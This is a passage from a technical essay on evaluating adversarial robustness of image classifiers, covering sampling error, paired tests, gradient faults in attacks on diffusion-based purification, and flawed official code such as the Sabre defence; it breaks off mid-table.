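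Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 46.84% ± 1.44 for DiffPure, well below earlier figures because they computed better gradients for the attack. They tested on 512 images, which gives this score an ordinary standard error of √(0.4684 × 0.5316 / 512), or 2.2 percentage points. The ±1.44 doesn't include this error, so it understates the total uncertainty.

The standard error of 2.2 points is for a single run, so it includes random variation from the run as well as from the draw of images. Subtracting the variance that Lee and Kim observed between runs leaves a standard error of about 1.7 points from the images alone. Averaging five runs reduces the between-run standard deviation of 1.44 points to a standard error of 1.44/√5, or about 0.6 points. Together, these give a standard error of about 1.8 points for the average and a 95% interval from roughly 43% to 50%. More runs on the same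 images could not bring the standard error below about 1.7 points.

The computing used for five runs on the same 512 images would have been better used for one run on 2,560 different images, which would have a standard error of about 1.0 point. An evaluator could divide those images into five groups of 512 and report the spread between the groups, which reflects both the sampling of images and the randomness of the run. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a defence's results vary from run to run, but a hundred images would often be enough for that.

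*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) shows how misleading a spread on fixed images can be. It studies classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of an image, which allows a proof that small changes cannot alter the outcome. Each method was trained from three random starting points (seeds), and the paper scores the same models on 200, 500 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The scores below are for correct predictions on unattacked images at one noise level, with the standard deviation over seeds in brackets:

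| Images | Earlier method, original settings | Earlier method, better settings | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70.7% (3.7) | 70.6% (1.0) | 72.6% (0.9) |
| 500 | 72.4% (2.6) | 75.6% (0.9) | 75.9% (0.9) |
| 10,000 | 73.7% (2.6) | 77.2% (0.2) | 77.7% (0.1) |

In the middle column, the score on 200 images is 6.6 points below the score on all 10,000, although the three seeds differed by only about a point. The standard error for 200 images is 3.0 points, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. Judging the gap by the variation between seeds would make it look impossible, at more than six standard deviations. Every method scored lower on the 200 images than on the full set at all four noise levels tested, by between 1.8 and 6.6 points.

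The small sample also distorted the comparison between methods. The new method appeared to beat the better-tuned earlier one by 2.0 points on 200 images, but its lead was 0.5 points on the full test set of 10,000. At a lower noise level, the new method trailed by 0.5 points on 200 images but led by 0.7 on the full set.

Differences in sample size are easy to miss when comparing with published work. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* reports that the released code for an earlier method evaluates it on 500 images, although the paper introducing the method describes using the full test set.

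### Comparing two defences on the same images

When two defences face the same images, evaluators can get much more out of a small sample by comparing the outcomes image by image. Suppose defence A survives on 70% of 2,500 images and defence B on 68%:

| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 1,600 | 150 |
| A fails | 100 | 650 |

If the evaluator knew only the two percentages, they would have to treat them as coming from separate samples. The standard error of the difference would then be

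√( (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 2,500 ) ≈ 1.31 points

so the two-point lead is about 1.5 standard errors. If the defences were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

The table contains more information. On 2,250 of the images the two defences had the same outcome, so these images do not help to decide which is better. A won 150 of the remaining 250 and lost 100. If the defences were equally good, each of these 250 images would be like a coin toss, and wins minus losses would have a standard deviation of √250, or about 15.8. The actual difference is 50:

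(150 − 100) / √(150 + 100) ≈ 3.2 standard errors

Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 comparisons. This calculation, called McNemar's test, is more sensitive here than an unpaired test because both scores vary with how hard the images are, and pairing removes that shared variation. The benefit depends on how often the defences agree. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 1,070 of the 2,500 images, and pairing would not help.

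With 512 images and the same rates, A would win about 31 and lose about 21. Its lead would still be two points, but that is only 0.7 standard errors if the results are treated as unpaired and 1.4 if paired. Both are below the usual threshold of 1.96. To reach it at these rates, the evaluator would need about 960 images with pairing and about 4,100 without.

The paired test needs the outcome for every image, which papers rarely print. Two papers that each use 512 images may have drawn different ones, which makes pairing impossible. Two scores near 70% from separate samples of 512 must differ by about 5.6 points to be 1.96 standard errors apart. If a paper publishes the indices of its images and lists those still classified correctly under attack, later authors can run the paired test without extra work.

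For randomised defences, one run per defence is enough for the test, although randomness in the runs adds disagreements between A and B and makes the test less sensitive. An evaluator with several runs can average each image's outcomes for A and for B, take the difference between the two averages, and compute the standard error of the mean difference over images. Treating five runs on 512 images as 2,560 separate results would be a mistake, because the five outcomes for one image are not independent.

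### Which subsets bias the result

A random subset may be unlucky, but it does not favour the defence. Let vᵢ be 1 if test image i survives the attack and 0 if it does not. Every image has the same chance, n/N, of entering the subset, so the average score over all possible subsets is

(1/n) · Σᵢ (n/N) · vᵢ = (1/N) · Σᵢ vᵢ

which is exactly the score on the full test set. This holds for 512 images and for 50. It is therefore wrong to accuse a paper of inflating its robust accuracy merely because it used a small random sample. The fair criticism is that the figure is imprecise.

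Accuracy measured on a sample of images is biased if the results influence which sample is reported. If the true accuracy is 70%, an evaluator who draws five subsets of 512 images and reports the best score overstates it by about 2.4 points on average. The same selection bias arises when settings are chosen on test data. It can happen unintentionally. For example, a developer might find a bug after a disappointing result, fix it, draw a new subset for the next run, and keep that subset because the score looks more plausible. Setting the random seed before the first attack and never changing it prevents this.

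An evaluator who takes the first n images of the test set has no seed to choose, and anyone can reproduce the sample. This works well if the order of the images is unrelated to their difficulty. But ImageNet's validation images are often stored in folders by class, with 50 images in each, so the first 512 would cover only 11 of the 1,000 classes. Shuffling the list once with a published seed avoids the problem.

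Some evaluators balance the classes by drawing the same number of images from each. When the test set itself is balanced, as CIFAR-10 is, this introduces no bias and slightly improves precision, because no class can be over-represented by chance. For example, if robust accuracy averages 70% and varies between the ten classes with a standard deviation of 15 points, balancing a sample of 512 images would reduce the standard error from 2.0 to 1.9 points. On ImageNet, a random sample of 512 images would include only about 400 of the 1,000 classes. The overall estimate would still be unbiased, but the sample would provide no data on accuracy for the other 600 or so classes.

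Testing only on images that the classifier already labels correctly overstates accuracy under attack. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) uses 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, one from each class. Clean accuracy on this sample is 100% by construction, so the share of images still classified correctly under attack has to be multiplied by the classifier's clean accuracy on unselected images. A larger sample chosen the same way would need the same correction.

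*Keep It Real* makes this correction. Its attack on the purifier started with 64 correctly classified images, of which about 28% survived on average. The paper multiplies this by the model's clean accuracy of 70.7% and reports 19.9%. With so few images, the standard error of the corrected figure is still about four percentage points. The paper also notes that even without an attack, this defence sometimes misclassifies an image it previously classified correctly, so the starting set depends on chance in a single run.

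Selective publication can bias a field's results even when every developer samples honestly. For example, many new defences might all have an accuracy of exactly 70% on the full test set, the same as the best existing one. If their developers tested them on 512 random images and published only those that scored at least 72%, about 16% would pass, and their published scores would average about 73%. Every published improvement would be false. If the developers had used 10,000 new images instead, fewer than one in 100,000 defences would have reached 72%.

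An evaluator can check whether a subset is unusual by comparing clean accuracy on it with clean accuracy on the full test set. This requires no attack, and for DiffPure one run over 10,000 images takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to attack 512. If clean accuracy is several points higher on the subset, robust accuracy on it is probably too high as well. The evaluator should then report the difference or attack more images, but should not keep drawing new subsets until one looks right.

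### Failures too rare for the sample

The formula for the standard error breaks down when nothing fails. If an attack succeeds on none of n images, p is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, which would mean certainty after any number of tests. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate f could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

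If an attack causes no failures on 100 images, the failure rate could still be 3%. With 512 images it could be 0.6%, and with 10,000 it could be 0.03%. The rule covers only failures that the attack can find, on images drawn in the same way as the test images.

Rare kinds of image cause the same difficulty. If one image in 500 shows its object from an unusual angle, a random sample of 512 will contain about one such image, and more than a third of samples will contain none. A defence could fail on every such image with no visible effect on its robust accuracy. An attacker who can choose the photograph would look for images like these.

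Jung and Szyller designed an audit that searches for weak spots. They take training images that already lie close to a boundary between classes and replace each label with the wrong class that a reference model ranks highest. They call these mislabelled images canaries. They then train the defence as usual and keep the canaries for which the model has learned the wrong label. On these, they run 20 steps of PGD to see whether a change within the usual limit of 8/255 makes the model predict the original label.

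On CIFAR-10, they replaced 1% of the training images with canaries:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Learned canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 51.31% | 36.82% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 64.29% |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images. The three methods are within three points of each other in robust accuracy but differ widely on the canaries. TRADES looks slightly weaker than the others by the ordinary measures but is clearly the strongest in the audit. With plain adversarial training, 61.13% of the learned canaries failed under a change of at most 4/255, half the budget. Robust accuracy at a single budget does not distinguish an image that fails at 1/255 from one that fails only at 8/255.

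Attacking more test images would not have revealed any of this, because a larger sample only makes the average more precise. But the recovery rates don't measure how often a defence fails on ordinary images. Jung and Szyller choose canaries that are close to a boundary, and the attack pushes each one towards the class the photograph really shows, which should be easier than pushing it away. One of their comparisons supports this. When they trained with TRADES and picked the canaries at random, still using the highest-ranked wrong class as the label, the attack recovered 53.91% of those the model had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 39.20% for the same model. A good part of the gap in the TRADES audit may therefore come from the wrong labels rather than from weak spots in the defence.

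Jung and Szyller also audited a certified defence based on randomised smoothing and had no failures, meaning they could not recover any canary within the certified radius, the distance within which the method guarantees a constant prediction. The percentages they report imply that the model had learned 234 of 500 canaries, so by the 3/n rule the failure rate among canaries of this kind could still be as high as 1.3%. With 5% canaries, the model learned about 1,490, again without a failure, which lowers the limit to 0.2%. The certificates were much weaker on the canaries, with an average radius of 0.061 compared with 0.449 on ordinary images.

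## Cutting the attack to save computing

An evaluator can also save computing by attacking each image less thoroughly. PGD can take ten steps instead of 200, start from one point instead of several, or average fewer gradients when the defence is random. The evaluator can leave out some of AutoAttack's four attacks, or use an approximate gradient that needs less memory. All of these shortcuts tend to weaken the attack, which makes the defence look more robust.

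### Why the error runs one way

For a deterministic model, extra steps and restarts, like extra attacks, can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. A longer attack from the same starting point tries every change the shorter one tried and more, and the evaluator counts an image as broken once any of them succeeds. An approximate gradient leads the attack to different points, so it may by luck succeed on an image where the exact gradient fails, but the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

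Testing more images does not remove this error. Suppose a share a of all images survives the attack and the true robust accuracy is R. With b = a − R, the mean squared error on n images is

b² + a(1 − a)/n

More images shrink only the second term.

*Keep It Real* shows how large b can be. It tests defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of them, a learned compressor called CRDR, can invent realistic detail during reconstruction. With that setting turned up, the defended classifier labels 62.02% of 5,000 clean ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy under PGD depends heavily on the number of steps:

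| PGD steps | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.08% | 36.10% | 24.36% | 13.86% |
| 50 | 38.08% | 23.30% | 10.86% | 4.06% |
| 100 | 37.12% | 20.84% | 8.86% | 2.54% |
| 200 | 36.70% | 19.94% | 7.46% | 1.84% |
| 400 | 36.92% | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.30% |

The small rise from 36.70% to 36.92% at 2/255 could not have happened if both runs had started from the same points and counted every success. Either the starting points differed or the evaluators scored only the last step, which can undo an earlier success.

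*Keep It Real* nevertheless uses ten attack steps for most of its results, including the 35.88% accuracy at 4/255 on which it bases its claim that CRDR is comparable in robustness to diffusion-based purification. With 400 steps, that accuracy falls by almost half.

### A full attack on few images or a weak attack on all

Running an attack for ten steps on 10,000 images takes as much computing as running it for 400 steps on 250 images. At a budget of 8/255, the table implies that the ten-step attack would overstate CRDR's robust accuracy by at least 17.9 points, however many images it covered. The estimate from the 400-step attack on 250 random images would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. It would also overstate the true value if a longer attack could break more images, but by less than the ten-step estimate would.

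The weak attack is the better choice only when b is smaller than the sampling error it avoids. This can happen with ordinary adversarially trained models. Doldo and colleagues tested seven of these on the CIFAR datasets, and adding random restarts to PGD lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points in any of them. Dropping the restarts to cover the whole test set would therefore add very little error. Leaving out other attacks can add more. The robust accuracy they measured with plain PGD was within three points of the RobustBench ensemble's figure on CIFAR-10, but only within seven on CIFAR-100.

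Combining the two approaches works better than using either alone. The evaluator runs a fast attack on every image, then a full attack on a random sample of the images the model still classifies correctly, since an image that has already fooled a deterministic model needs no further attack. If the model still classifies a share s of all images correctly after the fast attack, and a share u of the sampled images correctly after the full attack, its estimated robust accuracy is s · u.

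For CRDR at 8/255, s is 24.36% and u would be about 26.5%. With 250 sampled survivors, the standard error relative to the full test set of 10,000 images is

0.2436 × √(0.265 × 0.735 / 250) ≈ 0.7 points

The two stages together take 200,000 steps. The same number of steps would run a 400-step attack on 500 random images, with a standard error of about 1.1 points.

### Better gradients for diffusion purification

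Approximate gradients have caused larger errors than short attacks. DiffPure, the purification defence of Nie and colleagues, runs a denoising network 100 times for each CIFAR-10 image. Ordinary backpropagation would have to store the intermediate results of all 100 runs in memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver.

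Lee and Kim replaced it with what they call a surrogate process. The attacker runs a shorter version of the defence, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and backpropagates through that. The attacked images then go through the full defence. Lee and Kim used PGD with 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each step. At a budget of 8/255, the choice of gradient made this difference:

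| Gradient used against DiffPure | Denoising steps in the attacker's version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 100 | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |

The adjoint gradient did worst, although it followed all 100 steps. Coarser surrogates gave weaker attacks. An evaluator with enough memory for only four steps would have overstated DiffPure's accuracy by at least 16 points.

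The drop was even larger for GDMP, which purifies each image four times and steers the result towards the original input. Its original evaluation used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence in the forward pass but uses the gradient of a simpler function in the backward pass. GDMP scored 75.59% against BPDA and 24.06% against the surrogate. The steering was meant to preserve the content of the image, but it made GDMP less robust. Without it, GDMP scored 38.44%.

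SODEF, which passes a classifier's features through a differential equation, had scored 57.76% when attacked using adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim had enough memory to backpropagate through it directly and measured 49.28% with AutoAttack. This is lower than the classifier's 53.69% without SODEF, in line with the earlier re-evaluation by Croce and colleagues.

Lee and Kim found AutoAttack weaker than PGD against DiffPure. When both attacks averaged 20 gradients per step, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD, although PGD also took twice as many steps. They recommend using PGD to evaluate diffusion-based purification, and backpropagating through the whole defence wherever memory allows.

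*ADBM* (2024) followed that advice using gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This takes longer but gives the gradient of the full defence. Under an attack with 200 steps and 20 samples, DiffPure scored 45.83%. *ADBM* contrasts this with the 51.13% reported by Lee and Kim, who used a larger classifier for that figure than for their 46.84%. It also attributes an earlier checkpointed result of 53.52% to too few steps or samples.

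### How many gradients to average

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so noise matters when it flips a sign. Suppose the true gradient for one colour value is μ and single samples scatter around it with standard deviation σ. If the noise is roughly normal, the average of m samples has the right sign with probability

Φ( √m · |μ| / σ )

For a ratio |μ|/σ of 0.3, this is 62% with one sample, 83% with ten, 91% with 20 and over 99.9% with 128. Smaller gradients need many more samples.

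*ADBM* tested whether its settings were sufficient. Averaging 40 gradients instead of 20 gave 45.64%, and taking 400 steps instead of 200 gave 46.16%. Both are within the run-to-run variation of the original 45.83%. Sign errors at individual steps may partly cancel over 200 steps, so a modest number of samples can be enough in a long attack.

### What DiffBreak corrected

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu examined why exact gradients had given such different results in different papers in *DiffBreak* (2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025, revised February 2026). Checkpointing is exact only if the recomputed steps match the original ones, and the researchers found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined.

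One fault was a rounding error. A widely used library converts the starting time of the diffusion process into a different number format, while the checkpointing code may keep the original, so the two can pass slightly different times to the denoising network. On one CIFAR-10 image, the error in the gradient exceeded 90% of the gradient's length after 30 denoising steps and reached 100% at DiffPure's usual 100 steps. Kassis and colleagues take this to mean that the computed gradient was almost at right angles to the true one. Two vectors of equal length at right angles would differ by 141% of that length, so an error of 100% suggests a smaller angle, but the attack would still move in a substantially wrong direction.

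Another fault affects defences that steer purification towards the input, such as GDMP. The input then affects the result through two routes, but the earlier code included only one. On a test image, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the length of the gradient it was compared with. A third fault was specific to DiffHammer, an attack designed for purification defences. Its code computed the intermediate images with small steps but calculated the gradient as if the steps had been large.

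MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the generation. Because the input affects the output only through this steering, an attack that ignores it has no useful gradient. The defence's developers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% with the full gradient, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

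Correcting the gradients changed DiffPure's result less than the headline comparison suggests. Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack with ten steps and 128 samples, and judged each attacked image on one purification. DiffPure scored 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation that also used full gradients. They also claim a slight improvement over Lee and Kim, but the results they cite, 48.28% for DiffPure and 24.53% for GDMP, are exactly Lee and Kim's averages plus one standard deviation. Compared with the averages, the new attack was 1.2 points weaker on DiffPure and 4.5 points stronger on GDMP.

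The 48.05% was measured on 256 test images, so its standard error is about three points. Lee and Kim, *ADBM* and Kassis and colleagues therefore agree closely on DiffPure, measuring a robust accuracy of about 46% to 48% when one purification decides the outcome. The result from Kassis and colleagues also suggests that AutoAttack is not inherently weak against purification, since it nearly matched PGD once it had accurate gradients and more samples.

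### One purification, the worst of ten or a majority

*DiffBreak* also reports a much lower figure for DiffPure, 17.19%. Much of the difference comes from a change in what counts as a successful attack. If one purification of an attacked image fails with probability q and runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N runs is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

For q = 10% and N = 10 this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A majority vote has the opposite effect, because six of the ten runs must fail together:

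| Chance that one purification fails | At least one failure in ten | At least six failures in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 97% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% |

The attacked image is the same in all three columns, so an evaluator could report very different robust accuracies from the same attack at the same strength.

The right measure depends on the threat model. An attacker who gets one attempt faces a single purification. If a login system blocks an attacker after ten tries, the worst of ten is the right measure. Kassis and colleagues point out that an attacker can resubmit an image to a spam filter indefinitely, so the image will eventually get through if the defence has any chance of failing. They recommend that defenders switch to a majority vote.

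Their results allow a rough separation of the two effects. Each row below uses one rule for success. The first two rows use a smaller classifier than the last two:

| What counts as a successful attack | DiffPure, earlier attack | DiffPure, *DiffBreak* | GDMP, earlier attack | GDMP, *DiffBreak* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purification of the final image fails | 62.11% | 48.05% | 24.06% | 19.53% |
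| Any of 20 purifications of the final image fails | 56.25% | 30.86% | 40.97% | 10.55% |
| Any of ten fails, checked at every attack step | 36.91% | 17.19% | 31.05% | 7.03% |
| A majority of ten fails, checked at every attack step | – | 39.45% | – | 16.8% |

Accuracy was lower with better gradients in every row that allows a comparison, though the attacks also differed in other settings. For GDMP, the earlier figure is higher in the second row (40.97%) than in the first, although that row's rule is harsher on the defence. The two figures come from different research groups, and the attack behind the higher one must have been much weaker.

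The rule in the third row is harsher than "worst of ten" sounds. The attack takes up to 100 steps and tests ten purifications at each, and it succeeds if any one of these up to 1,000 purifications fails. If each purification had a 1% chance of failing, the attack would succeed on more than 99.99% of images. Kassis and colleagues compare the 17.19% with a clean accuracy of 89.06%, which they measured with one purification per image. Running up to 1,000 purifications of each clean image would show how much of the drop comes from the extra tries alone.

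The majority vote is less sensitive to luck, but repeated checking affects it too. If each purification fails 30% of the time, a vote of ten purifications fails 4.7% of the time, and the probability that at least one of 100 such votes fails is 99%. With 128 purifications per vote, that kind of luck practically disappears. DiffPure's accuracy rose from 39.45% to 47.72% with this larger vote, even though the attack also had better gradients, so part of the attack's success against votes of ten was probably luck.

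When Kassis and colleagues checked 128 purifications at each of up to 100 steps, 45 of the 256 images never failed. With as many as 12,800 purifications per image, the 3/n rule implies that each of these images probably fails less than about 0.03% of the time along the attack's path. It seems that this attack cannot break DiffPure on some images, and that many others fail only some of the time.

An evaluator can avoid most of this ambiguity by saving each attacked image after the attack finishes and purifying it again, perhaps 100 times. The share of failures estimates q for that image without the bias of stopping the attack when it happens to succeed by chance. Anyone can then calculate the expected result for one purification, the worst of ten or a majority vote. This adds little computation, since purifying an image takes far less time than attacking it.

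Kassis and colleagues also attack DiffPure's majority vote with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%. They limit these changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓ∞ budget, so the 3% is weak evidence about robustness to ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

### What a full attack costs

*ADBM* calculates that an attack on DiffPure with 200 steps and 20 samples calls the denoising network 400,000 times per image. The two-day attack on a purifier in *Keep It Real* processed 16 images a day on each A100 GPU. At that rate, one GPU would need about a month for 512 images and more than eight years for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

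Other evaluations take similarly long. Lee and Kim needed almost ten days on one A100 for an experiment that backpropagated through 30 calls, or about 50 images a day if they used their usual sample size. Kassis and colleagues report 75 seconds for one attack step on an ImageNet image with eight purified copies. They used 16 copies and up to 100 steps, so an unsuccessful attack on one image would take about four hours.

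Running parts of the attack in parallel can save some of this computing time without weakening it. Kassis and colleagues purify many copies of one image at once, whereas earlier code processed them in sequence. For CIFAR-10, an attack step takes about 17 seconds with one copy or ten, and 53 seconds with 128. Running 128 copies in sequence would take about 41 times as long as running them in parallel.

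Developers can also change the defence itself so that testing it takes less computing. *ADBM* tried DiffPure with a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising. DiffPure's robust accuracy was then 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 42.16% with five, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 92.38%. The five-step version needs a twentieth of the calls to the diffusion model. *ADBM* estimates that attacking it thoroughly takes about as much computing as a standard AutoAttack evaluation.

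### Stopping early without losing strength

Doldo and colleagues found a way to shorten PGD on deterministic models without changing its result. They noticed that when PGD fails, it often enters a loop. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next change to the image depends only on the current one, so once a change recurs, the attack will repeat the same loop forever. Every point on that loop has already failed to fool the model, so the evaluator can stop the attack at the first repeat.

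The attack typically loops when the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the budget. One step moves the image past the best point on the budget's boundary, and the next step moves it back. Doldo and colleagues detect these loops with little computation by storing a short numerical fingerprint of each change to the image instead of the change itself.

They tested 12 robust models with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. On one CIFAR-10 model, the method cut the total from 5.97 million steps to 0.22 million, or by 96%, and robust accuracy stayed at 59.61%. Savings on the five ImageNet models ranged from 42% to 92%. Two CIFAR-100 models rarely produced loops within the limit, so the method saved less than 2% on them.

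Most of the remaining savings come from stopping each attack as soon as it succeeds. The median successful attack on these models needed two or three steps, but Doldo and colleagues found that three popular attack libraries ran all the steps even after the attack had succeeded.

Neither shortcut can be applied unchanged to randomised defences. Fresh noise changes the gradient, so an attack that returns to an earlier point may take a different path from there. The noise also means that a single success may be due to chance.

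### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

An evaluator can test the gradient before running a full attack. With the random numbers held fixed, one moves the image a tiny distance h in some direction v and compares the change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts:

( L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ) / 2h ≈ v · ∇L(x)

A clear mismatch in several directions points to a coding error or a poor approximation. In a related check, Kassis and colleagues confirmed that every intermediate image recomputed for the gradient exactly matched the one from the original purification.

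Doubling the number of steps or samples shows whether the attack has levelled off. *ADBM* passes this check on DiffPure. For CRDR at 8/255, going from 200 to 400 steps still lowered the result by one percentage point, so the 6.46% is probably a little too high.

An attack can also level off because its gradient is useless. *Keep It Real* tested a compressor called Hyperprior that scored 78.72% at 8/255 after ten steps and 79.18% after 400 steps on a smaller set of images. By this check alone, the attack would look complete. Its results at different budgets show otherwise:

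| Defence and attack, 400 steps | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, its own gradient | 79.20% | 79.06% | 78.92% | 79.18% | 77.84% |
| Hyperprior, random numbers as the gradient | 79.20% | 79.10% | 79.22% | 78.74% | 76.58% |
| JPEG, its own gradient | 71.02% | 1.44% | 0.26% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Accuracy should fall as the attack budget grows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a deterministic classifier cannot do better than chance on balanced classes. Hyperprior's accuracy barely moves as the budget grows, and attacks that use its real gradient work no better than attacks that use random numbers. When *Keep It Real* replaced that gradient with one from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 0.02%.

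Accuracy that falls as the perturbation budget grows is only limited evidence of robustness at small budgets. *Keep It Real* argues that if a defence fails at large budgets, its accuracy at small ones probably reflects real robustness. But an attack using poor gradients may find some of the many adversarial examples within a large budget and still miss the few within a small one.

Comparing attackers with different knowledge can also reveal a failed attack. An attack that ignored Hyperprior and targeted only the classifier reduced accuracy to 48.76% at 4/255, while the attack with full access to the defence reduced it only to 78.84%. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so if the better-informed attack lowers accuracy less, it has failed.

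*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes measurements that detect common faults in individual attack runs. For example, the gradients may be zero or unavailable, the loss may still be improving when the attack ends, or the attack may find a successful change but not return it. The repair depends on the fault, such as using a different loss, running more steps or keeping the best point found.

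*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the binarisation test, which checks an attack on a problem with a known solution. For each test image, the evaluator replaces the network's last layer with a new two-class layer, fitted so that at least one allowed change to the image crosses into the other class. An adversarial example is therefore guaranteed, and an adequate attack should find it. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. Passing does not prove that an attack is strong enough for the original network, whose last layer may be harder to attack than its replacement.

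## What official code and settings secure, and what they carry over

Attacking a published defence requires a working copy of it, so many papers state that they used the official code and settings, meaning those released by the developers of a defence or attack. Readers then know where the software came from, but it may still contain faults, and its settings may not suit the defence under test.

### Why papers rely on official code

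Rebuilding a defence from its paper is slow and error-prone. In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues treat the source code as the definitive reference, because an eight-page conference paper often cannot fit every detail. They mention an earlier re-evaluation of defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, in which re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

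Official code also makes comparisons fairer. A developer who has spent months tuning a new defence and a few days reimplementing an existing one will probably end up with a weak copy, which exaggerates the new defence's lead. Running the existing defence's official code and weights avoids this.

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release the same model they evaluated. If they release a different one, later researchers cannot compare their results exactly with the published figures. Releasing the model matters most when other researchers can't afford to train it themselves. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a given input. Developers usually write code to run an evaluation efficiently, but an outsider starting an attack needs a simple and correct way to run the defence.

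Even a faithful run of official code can understate a rival defence's performance, because the official settings may not be the best ones. In the randomised-smoothing comparison described earlier, better settings for the older method cut the new method's lead on 10,000 images from 4.0 points to 0.5.

### A budget that was really a step size

A symbol may have a different meaning in the code than in a paper. Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, compared their detector with the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. They report that ε in the Mahalanobis code sets the size of a single PGD step, whereas most papers use ε for the limit on the total change to the input.

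If ε limits the whole change, the attack can take any number of steps and no colour value will move by more than ε. If ε is the step size and nothing limits the total, T steps can move a value by up to T · ε. For ε = 8/255, the two readings give:

| PGD steps | Largest change if ε limits the total | Largest change if ε is one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 5 | 8/255 | 40/255 |
| 10 | 8/255 | 80/255 |
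| 16 | 8/255 | 128/255 |
| 50 | 8/255 | 255/255 (the full range) |

After 16 steps, the attacker could have turned every image the same uniform grey, and after 50 it could have replaced any image with any other.

The last column gives maximum values, which an attack reaches only if the gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the sign flipped at random, ten steps would typically move a value by √10 × 8/255, or about 25/255, which is three times the nominal budget. Goibert and colleagues do not state how many steps the Mahalanobis code takes, so we cannot tell from the table how large the changes in the original experiments were. In their own experiments, they took 50 steps of 2ε/50 and clipped the total change to ε.

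An attack that exceeds its stated budget makes an ordinary classifier's defence look worse than it is, but it makes a detector look better, because larger changes are easier to detect, as Ma and colleagues' two versions of BIM showed. Goibert and colleagues also conclude that the oversized attacks improved the Mahalanobis results.

They did not measure by how much. With their own attack at ε = 0.01, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 77.2% on a ResNet trained on house numbers, even when they fitted it on attacked images. But they also switched off the detector's small adjustment to each input and replaced its logistic regression with a support vector machine, and either change could have lowered the score. Running the original code twice, with and without a limit on the total change, would isolate the effect.

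If several detectors are tested against the same oversized attack, the comparison may still be fair, but none of the scores applies to the stated budget. An evaluator can catch the error without reading any code by saving the attacked images, subtracting the originals and finding the largest absolute difference, which should not exceed ε for an ℓ∞ attack.

### Sabre and its successive code releases

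Official code may also contain a fault that produces the published result. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defence that filters each image's frequencies and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes two results that should have prompted a search for errors. In one, the defence paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. This is impossible, because that budget lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square. Carlini puts the highest possible accuracy at 10%, though the exact ceiling is 11.35% because the test set contains slightly more ones than any other digit.

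The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence had improved accuracy by removing noise from the images. Carlini objected that leaving the images unchanged would then be a stronger attack than any the paper had used.

The fault was in the attack code, which used BPDA to replace the filter's gradient with that of a simpler function. This substitution helps only when the real gradient is unusable. The filter's gradient evidently was usable, because the attack succeeded after a one-line change removed the substitution. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

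Diallo and Patras said that their first release had been incomplete and published a new version, which led to two more rounds:

| Official code | What the developers changed | Carlini's change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | – | Removed BPDA from the filter | Robust accuracy of 0% |
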